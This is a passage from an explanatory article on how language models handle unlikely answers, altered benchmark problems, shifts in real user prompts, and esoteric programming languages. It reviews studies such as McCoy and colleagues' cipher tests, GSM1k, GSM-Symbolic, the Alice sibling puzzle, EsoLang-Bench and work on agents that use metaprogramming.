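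The formula describes the problem that the network has to solve, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network carries out this multiplication. The prior also depends on the context, not only on how common a sentence is. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word. The instructions had mentioned ciphers, which made words about ciphers more likely in the answer.

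McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, also ran the tests on Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a significant effect in all but two combinations of the five models and five tasks. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 at decoding messages, where it decoded none, and Claude 3 at forming acronyms. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, so it seems to have learned a more general method, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.

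### Why the input matters least

The probability of the input had much less effect. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to encode sentences with a shift of 13, it got 21% of ordinary sentences and 11% of shuffled sentences right. They found no significant difference for reversing sentences, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms. This fits the Bayesian argument. A model can often apply a rule to words it has rarely seen, but the prior over answers affects its output whenever it is at all uncertain.

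Moving a letter 13 places forward in a 26-letter alphabet gives the same result as moving it 13 places back, so encoding and decoding are the same function. But with ordinary sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% on decoding, where the answer was English, and 21% on encoding, where the answer was gibberish.

Birthdays are the exception, because a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the people mentioned most often on the web and 23% of those mentioned least often.

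Language models seem to do arithmetic better with common numbers, even though the same rules apply to all numbers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on the Pile. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first number occurs in the Pile. Even the rare ones occur millions of times. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of the products right overall. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the first numbers than for the least common tenth. For addition, it got 88% right overall, with a gap of 17 points.

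The gap in multiplication probably overstates the effect of frequency, because small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. The counting experiment dealt with this problem by comparing each common number with its neighbours. Razeghi and colleagues also found that the gap almost disappeared when the model converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, the model did this almost perfectly for both common and rare numbers. Frequency may therefore matter mainly where a model has not fully learned the rule.

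The search of the Pile by Merrill and colleagues shows that the prior affects predictions in ordinary text. For strings of more than ten tokens whose beginning occurred in the Pile, Pythia-12B's loss on the last token was roughly half as large when the full string occurred there too. The comparison is imperfect because an ending that is easy to guess is also more likely to have been written before, though they consider this a minor problem.

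Language models repeat more of their training text when the most probable token is always chosen. When software sampled tokens from Pythia-12B's probabilities, 93% of the ten-token strings it produced were absent from the Pile, the model's training data, compared with 69% when it always chose the most probable token. How often a label appears in the training text can also distort benchmarks. The label "a)" occurs about 25 million times in the Pile and "d)" about 11 million times, so a multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of the labels may favour "a)".

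### What reasoning changes

The Bayesian argument suggests that models would decode a message better by working through it letter by letter. They make fewer mistakes that way, which strengthens the evidence while leaving the prior unchanged. When McCoy and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write out intermediate steps, decoding improved substantially. However, accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13 and was higher with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 2. The models also still did better on ordinary sentences than on shuffled ones.

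OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was a stronger test because it is a reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher, o1 decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. GPT-4 had scored far lower on both, at 51% and 13%, but the gap was no smaller for o1. On likely answers, o1's error rate was about a sixth of GPT-4's (8% against 49%), while on unlikely answers it was still more than half (53% against 87%).

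The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 scored about equally on common and rare versions. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, a task at which GPT-4 had almost never succeeded. Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It was also better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the answers were unlikely.

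Some difficulties show up in the length of the chain of thought but not in accuracy. OpenAI did not show users o1's reasoning, but it reported how many tokens the reasoning used. In all four tasks where the researchers varied how likely the answer was, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though its accuracy was almost the same. In the other tasks, the rare version sometimes took no more tokens than the common one.

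A language model can write out a rule correctly and still not apply it reliably. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o to encode and decode English words and nonsense words by shifting each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. In one condition, GPT-4o first had to write a table showing which letter stands for which, and these tables were always correct. But when the shift was 6 places, only 10% of the texts it then produced were correct for English words, and none were correct for nonsense words.

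GPT-4o did better when it could answer in any format, because it then spelled out the steps when decoding. With shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the English texts, and 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense ones. There were only 25 texts of each kind, so each text accounts for four percentage points. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of common words. That would help mainly with a shift of 3, but English words also had a large advantage with shifts of 6 and 9, whose coded words are rare on the web. A preference for real words as answers explains the pattern better. Musawi and Lu also saw cases in which the steps were correct but the final answer was wrong.

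o1 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so these results do not settle how large the effect is in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. A higher score on the old tests would not show that it has gone, as the harder tests of o1 demonstrated. A convincing test needs problems on which the model still makes mistakes, or a comparison of how much reasoning it needs. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* offers a third approach.

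The 2026 paper gives the small open models Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 random strings of letters in place of coded messages. A random string fits every shift equally well, so any consistent preference for particular shifts must come from the model's prior.

### A bias that computation can outweigh

GPT-4's failures in 2023 meet the first of the three conditions for a systematic breakdown, since task frequency and answer probability predicted where it would fail. They probably also meet the condition of matched difficulty, because the same procedure solves the easy and hard versions. But McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same items. They suspect that people would also misread "owl" as "own", but would be less affected than GPT-4 by an unusual shift.

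It is unclear whether the failures persist when models can reason and use tools. In o1, reasoning removed most of the disadvantage of rare tasks, but much less of the disadvantage of unlikely answers. A few lines of Python can decode any shift cipher, however improbable the message is. But the model has to recognise that it needs the program, and GPT-4 judged this poorly. McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had answered wrongly, which involved counting, swapping words and decoding. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated every question 1. The model also has to copy the program's output exactly. In an earlier experiment they cite, models told to repeat a sentence containing a typing error often corrected it.

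This looks more like a bias toward likely text than a missing ability. The models can often carry out the procedure, and working more carefully makes them more likely to reach the correct answer, but the bias remains. It mostly helps in everyday use, since most messages are ordinary sentences and most apparent typos are unintended. It does harm when unusual wording is intentional, as in a quotation whose misprint must be kept or a well-known puzzle with one word changed.

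## Do models that pass familiar tests fail when the problems are altered?

Researchers who suspect that a model has memorised a test can write fresh problems of the same kind, change surface details such as names and numbers, or change an assumption so that the usual answer becomes wrong. A model with a general method should solve fresh problems and problems with new numbers about as well as the familiar ones. It may still make mistakes when an assumption changes, as in the counterfactual tasks described earlier.

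### Fresh problems of the same kind

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a collection of school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Developers have quoted scores on its 1,319 test questions for years, and the questions are all on the web. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models. One problem is to find the price at which a man must sell six shares, bought for $40 each, to make a profit of $24. The researchers at first kept the set private.

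The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on number of steps and size of answers, then ran three checks. People shown four old problems and one new one picked the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally badly on both sets. The new problems therefore seem no harder, and perhaps slightly easier.

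The table shows how many percentage points higher each family's models scored on the old problems than on the new ones. A negative number means a model did better on the new problems.

| Family | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Phi | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Mistral, except Mistral Large | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude 2.1 and 3 | −2.2 | 0.9 |
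| Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 | −3.8 | 0.6 |

For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to three points. Changing the prompt also changed the gap, from 6.2 points to 2.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 0.5 to 3.5 for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figure for any one model is therefore unreliable, but the result is harder to dismiss for a family like Phi, in which all six models did better on the old problems.

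Even the models with large gaps between their old and new scores solved many of the new problems. Phi-2 scored 57% on the old set and 50% on the new one, so memorised answers can account for only a small part of its score.

Memorisation does not fully explain the gaps either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, assuming that models assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36, which is fairly weak. One mathematics model with a gap of 7.2 points assigned the questions rather low probabilities. The Llemma models had a few of the questions in their training data but showed almost no gap. Developers can also tailor a model to a test without training it on the test questions, for example by generating similar practice problems or by releasing whichever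 version scores best.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. The more plausible explanation is that a strong model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. The alternative is that the company kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone, which Zhang and colleagues think is unlikely.

A benchmark can have both contaminated problems and faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 often-failed problems that OpenAI examined, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. A model may therefore pass a problem because it remembers the solution, which raises its score, or fail one that it solved correctly, which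 lowers it.

### New names and numbers in old problems

Unlike writing new problems, changing the details of old ones keeps their structure exactly the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. In a question about the price of a phone call, for example, the rates and the length of the call became variables. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and gave the tests to 25 models.

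Most models scored higher on the 100 original questions than on the average new test. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, and Gemma2-9b-it from 87% to 79.1%. Scores also varied from one new test to another, by about 15 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that models match patterns in their training data instead of reasoning formally. But the stronger models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%.

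Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected to the statistical test Mirzadeh and colleagues used. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original questions as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from it. For Phi-3.5-mini, the new scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the standard error of their average was $3.4/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.5 points. On this test, a gap of 5.9 points, about 12 times the standard error, looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference.

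But the original score comes from only 100 questions and is itself uncertain. A test that treats both scores as samples uses the standard error

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{5000}\right)}$$

where p is the accuracy on all the questions together. With p at 0.822, this is about 3.9 points. The gap is then only 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least as large about once in eight times. It does not help much that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions. All the models answered the same 100 questions, and if these happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would show a gap.

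Chance alone could explain the variation in scores between the new tests. If a model had an 82% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.4 observed.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands how to price a phone call should get every version right, not a random 82% of them. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it does not support the more important claim that the models did better on the original questions because they had been trained on them.

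Harder arithmetic may also explain part of the drop, because the new versions have more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of the individual calculations it wrote out right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the final answer wrong, that difference would account for about two points of the eight-point drop.

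### One puzzle with four pairs of numbers

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) found much larger swings by studying a single puzzle in depth. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also their sister. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

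The researchers made four variations with different small numbers, none above 7, and asked each model every variation at least 30 times with each type of prompt. Some prompts asked only for the answer, while others encouraged the model to think carefully first. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one variation and almost always right on another, whichever prompt they used. Averaged over the four variations, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other conventional models scored below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

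The statistical objection to GSM-Symbolic does not apply to swings this large. A model that was right half the time on every variation would score between about 32% and 68% in 95% of sets of 30 trials, so chance cannot explain one score near zero and another near 100%. But thirty answers to one question only show how reliably a model answers that question; they don't test it on different problems. Nezhurina and colleagues consider the lack of variety in their problems the study's main weakness.

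They also tested whether the models lacked some simpler skill that the puzzle requires. Three control problems began with the same sentence about Alice but asked different questions:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, which the problem already states.
- How many siblings does Alice have? This requires adding N and M.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, the same as in the original puzzle.

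Models that almost always failed the original did well on all three, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The models could therefore process the numbers, follow the family relations and identify Alice as a girl. The original puzzle also requires working from the brother's point of view, which the models did for some numbers but not for others.

Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults solve the puzzle easily, but their main result doesn't depend on this. Even a person who found the puzzle tricky would hardly find it easy with one pair of small numbers and nearly impossible with another, so the study meets the condition of matched difficulty unusually well. It doesn't meet the condition that the failures be predictable from the training data, because nobody has shown that the numbers on which the models succeed are more common there. The study is therefore better evidence that the models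 reason unreliably than that their training data has gaps.

#### Can a published puzzle still be a test?

The original puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved all four variations nearly every time, as well as a version with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on some variations of a very similar puzzle that mentions both Alice and Bob and was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into Claude's training data.

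To show that leakage could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most variations of the original and on the version with Bob, but remained poor on the puzzle with both Alice and Bob. This pattern resembles Claude's results but does not show that leakage caused them. The two releases were only about a month apart, which left little time for a new puzzle to enter the training data. The other puzzle may also have been harder for Claude.

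Reasoning models were tested on newer versions of the puzzle, including one about male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters. The table compares accuracy on this version with scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
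| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning training helped a great deal. DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model that DeepSeek-R1 was built from, averaged well below 20% across the three newer puzzles. But scores differed widely between variations, even for DeepSeek-R1 and the other open reasoning models. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini differed little between variations, and both models averaged above 70%.

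Nezhurina and colleagues note that the two OpenAI models may have trained on similar puzzles. The same could be true of any model whose training data are secret, so this possibility alone is not reason to discount a good score. Finding out would require testing the models on another new version of the puzzle.

The study appeared in January 2026, but the models it tested are now old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini from January 2025. The models in the GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic studies all date from 2024 or earlier. The results show that models with high benchmark scores once failed very easy problems, but they do not show that current models still do.

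### A clause that changes nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added irrelevant information to their problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the fruit makes no difference, so the total is 190. The model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

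| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

These drops are far too large to be chance. Examples did not help much either. Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed about the same when the prompt contained eight solved problems, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored.

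The added clause breaks an unwritten rule of school mathematics that every number in a problem is needed to solve it. Models and people have both seen many problems that follow this rule, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on the altered problems. Some of the clauses might mislead a careful reader. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers mean to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. The kiwi problem does not have this ambiguity. Without human scores, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the models and how much from the wording.

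### Familiar tasks under different rules

Counterfactual tasks state the changed assumption, so the model doesn't have to guess what the question means. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks in their usual form and in altered forms. The models had to add numbers in base nine as well as base ten, predict the output of a version of Python that numbers list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

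They also tested whether the models had understood the new rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next in the given base, and for chess, where the pieces start. A model that passed this check but failed the main task had understood the new rule and could not apply it.

GPT-4 usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual ones. So it had learned something more general than a list of answers, though its skill was partly tied to the usual conditions. The models also did better on the more familiar altered tasks. For example, they added more accurately in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven. Base nine is in principle no harder than base eight, so this difference is stronger evidence for the role of training data than the drop in accuracy from base ten.

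Most people would also be slower and make more mistakes adding in base nine than in base ten. To add 15 and 26 in base nine, a person has to notice that 5 + 6 is one nine and two left over, write 2 and carry 1, which gives 42. The steps are the same in both bases, but an adult knows by heart that 5 + 6 is 11 and has to resist writing it. With paper and enough time, a person could check every step, so the most useful comparison would give people and models problems in both bases without time pressure.

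#### The dispute over altered alphabets

Researchers have tested both people and models on letter puzzles, and they disagree about the results. In one such puzzle, "abcd" becomes "abce", and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way. The obvious answer is "ijkm", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on puzzles like this and on several other kinds of analogy. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

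However, such puzzles are common on the web, and so is the alphabet, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rewrote them with altered alphabets printed in the prompt. If "m" and "t" are swapped, for example, the letter after "l" is "t" and the right answer is "ijkt". People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the usual one. The GPT models did worse, and their accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar. Yet the models could usually give the next letter in an altered alphabet when asked directly. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than the original results had suggested.

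Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in the same year that the altered puzzles also test counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, the solver has to work out a letter's position in a list and move along it, and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. In their view, the models failed because of the counting, not because they couldn't see the analogy.

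The reply shows that GPT-4 could find the relation between the letters, since otherwise it could not have written a program to apply it. But people solved the same puzzles without a computer, so Lewis and Mitchell were still right that the model depended on the usual alphabet more than people did. The dispute is partly about whether the ability in question is just finding the relation, which GPT-4 could do, or also applying it to unfamiliar material without help, which GPT-4 did less reliably than people.

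The human scores rule out the explanation that the new alphabets simply made the puzzles harder for everyone. These studies did not rule out the same explanation for base nine or the misleading clauses.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

A model can also rely on the grammar of a question instead of its content. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. Questions about geography often follow certain patterns, such as "Where is Paris located?" A model that has seen a pattern mostly in geography questions may learn to associate it with geography. It may then answer "France" to a nonsensical question with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

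Researchers trained versions of OLMo 2, an open model, on artificial data in which particular sentence patterns went with particular subjects. The models became less accurate when a question about one subject used a pattern they had learned with another, even though the question's meaning was clear. The researchers also found signs of the same problem in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which were not trained on this data.

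The response to the nonsensical question is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy. A person asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" by a stranger might also guess that it was about where Paris is. The drop in accuracy is harder to excuse, since the model fails clear questions because their grammar is unusual for the subject.

### Shifts in what real users ask

Researchers design all of these alterations, but prompts also change as new people start using a model. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million real prompts to OpenAI's models and the models' answers. They used only the English prompts and sorted them by date, place and type of user. They defined the types of user by when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent.

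They then trained three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on different parts of the data. For each comparison, they trained one copy of a model on prompts from the same group as the test prompts, and another copy on prompts from a different group or an earlier period. Both copies answered the same new prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The copy with mismatched training lost 73% of the time on average.

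This figure means that the judge preferred the other answer in 73% of comparisons, not that accuracy fell by 73%. The preference may have been slight, and both answers may have been good. Two equally good copies would each lose a little under half the comparisons, with the rest ending in ties. The average also combines very different results. The table includes MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, which was 0.96 for random samples of the prompts.

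| What differed | Similarity (MAUVE) | Mismatched copy lost | Mismatched copy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Training on older prompts did little harm, though the loss grew with the gap in time. This comparison was also the mildest, because the copy with up-to-date training could also learn from the older months. Training on prompts from a different type of user did great harm, although the measured distance between training and use was smaller than it was for prompts from different periods. Measured distance therefore does not predict the size of the loss across the three cases, which it should do if distance alone were the cause.

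Repeated prompts may explain part of this. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often resend the same template with small changes. They removed overlap between the training and test prompts, but near-duplicates from the same person could remain. The matching training prompts may therefore have included some very close to the test prompts, which would give the copy of the model trained on them an advantage much like the one contamination gives on a benchmark.

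## How do models cope with languages they have hardly seen?

When a model fails at a problem in an unfamiliar language, the difficulty may lie in the language or in the problem itself. Programming languages make it easier to separate the two, because researchers can set the same problem in several languages and check the answers by computer. *EsoLang-Bench*, which first appeared in March 2026, tested models on the same 80 short problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or experiments and rarely use for practical work.

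- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which change the numbers in a row of memory cells.
- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and the computer can move through it up, down, left or right.
- Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which nouns such as "hero" and "pig" stand for 1 and −1.

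The problems range from adding two integers to counting how many pairs in a list are in the wrong order. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. The prompt contained full documentation of the language, so the models did not have to remember any commands.

The best of the five models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in the esoteric languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98. It got that score when it could see the output or error message of each failed program and revise its answer up to five times. It solved nine problems this way, all from the easiest twenty, and two when it could not revise its answer.

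Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped. The five models together solved 26 of 2,000 problems without examples and 31 with them, a gain of a quarter of a percentage point. The reported gain is larger, at 0.8 points, which matches the average rise in each language's best score. Examples can help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. *EsoLang-Bench* cites a study in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

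### What changes when a model can run code

Few programmers could write Brainfuck correctly from a manual without running it. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested models under easier conditions. They used six coding agents, which are models in a harness that lets them edit files and run commands. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in one long session per language. It could run programs as often as it liked, reuse code from earlier problems and submit up to three solutions per problem. After each submission, it was told how many of the six tests the program had passed, but it did not see the tests. The study left out Unlambda because the program that runs Unlambda code was too slow.

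| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

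These differences are not due to chance. When Sharma and colleagues repeated every session twice, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems out of 80. The same six models score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI audited. Those scores were almost no help in predicting that Kimi K2.5 would solve so few of these problems and GPT-5.4 nearly all of them.

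GPT-5.4 came out in the same month as *EsoLang-Bench*, so it is unlikely to have trained on solutions to these problems. It may well have seen other programs in the four languages, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were absent from its training data.

### Writing Brainfuck through Python

The strongest agents usually did not write Brainfuck themselves. They wrote Python programs that produced it.

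A small example shows why. In Brainfuck, `+` and `-` change the number in the current cell by one, `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, and square brackets repeat whatever is between them until the current cell holds zero. If two neighbouring cells hold 2 and 3, the program `[->+<]` adds the numbers. Starting from the first cell, it repeatedly subtracts one from that cell and adds one to the second, so after two rounds the cells hold 0 and 5.

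Adding two numbers that a user types in is much harder. The program reads them one character at a time, and it reads the character "5" as its code, 53. Each cell can hold at most 255, so a program that handles large numbers has to store each digit in its own cell, carry between cells, deal with minus signs and turn the result back into characters. The programmer has to keep track of what each cell contains and which one is current.

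Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and the longest was 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and the model's handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. The model then wrote a small Python library that tracked the current cell, assigned cells to particular purposes, and could copy, compare and add numbers. It used this library to generate a program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests. It kept using the library for later problems, though its instructions had not suggested the method.

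Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. To find out how much it mattered, they reran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and allowed them to write only Brainfuck. Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98 under the same rule.

The comparison may slightly overstate the effect of metaprogramming, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command line, which agents also use for other purposes, such as running a program on many inputs. Still, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the problems without a generator, compared with 6.2% with five rounds of feedback in *EsoLang-Bench*. Unlimited attempts and a long session seem to help even when the model has to write every symbol itself.

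Python was not essential. When the generator had to be in JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. When it had to be in Rust, Opus 4.6 solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

#### Why weaker agents did not do the same

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the weaker agents would solve more problems if they were given the idea of writing a generator. In the first test, they described the method in the prompt, with detailed advice on how to lay out the cells and handle digits. In the second, they added a library of working Python code for generating Brainfuck, without solutions to any of the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

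| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advice made almost no difference, but the library raised Sonnet 4.6 to the level of Opus 4.6. So Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method but could not build the tools it required. Haiku 4.5 could not use the tools even when it had them, and its score stayed near the bottom whether it could run three programs per problem or an unlimited number.

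### From 0% to 100% on Whitespace

The two studies differ most in GPT-5.4's results on Whitespace. In *EsoLang-Bench*, it solved none of the 80 problems with any of five prompting methods, or with eight independent attempts at each problem. In the other study, working as an agent, it solved all 80 in each of three sessions.

The commands are simple. To store the number 72, the code for the letter H, a Whitespace program uses two spaces for the command and a third for the plus sign. It then writes 72 in binary, 1001000, with a tab for every 1 and a space for every 0, and ends with a line break. If S, T and L stand for space, tab and line break, the whole instruction is SSSTSSTSSSL. Printing the letter takes four more characters, TLSS.

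A model that answers directly has to produce hundreds of such characters without a mistake. The models did not get that far, because they added visible text, such as an English introduction, even when the prompt told them to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. According to *EsoLang-Bench*, the interpreter rejects a program that contains visible characters, but the instructions for the agents said that it ignores them. This discrepancy probably matters little, because the spaces in an English sentence would count as part of the program even if the interpreter ignored the visible characters.

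The tokenisers, which split text into tokens, did not cause the failures. When the researchers gave the models a correct Whitespace program to continue from, the tokenisers reproduced it exactly.

Before attempting the first problem, the strongest agents built assemblers, programs that turn readable commands like "push 72" into the right spaces and tabs. One assembler was 84 lines long. The agents could then write and correct readable commands instead of spaces and tabs.

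The assembler is the most likely reason for the jump from 0% to 100%, though the two studies differ in other ways. The agents could run programs without limit, submit three solutions and keep their earlier work. Interpreter feedback alone can't explain the jump, because GPT-5.4 still scored 0% after five rounds of it. Sharma and colleagues report a ban on generators only for Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and their paper is inconsistent about Whitespace. The main text treats Whitespace programs as often short enough to write directly, but an appendix states that a script has to produce them.

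Whatever the exact cause, GPT-5.4 succeeded with a short reference guide and skills it had learned from other languages, and did not need more Whitespace programs in its training data. Its failure in *EsoLang-Bench* therefore does not meet the third condition for a systematic breakdown, that the loss persists when the model has tools. Kimi K2.5, however, had similar tools and still solved no more than 6.3% of the problems in three of the four languages.

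### Scarce languages and awkward ones

*EsoLang-Bench* attributes the low scores mainly to a lack of training data, citing how few GitHub repositories these languages have. But the five languages differ a great deal from one another, and the number of repositories a language has does not predict its score.

| Language | Repositories | GPT-5.4's best score in *EsoLang-Bench* | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
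|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

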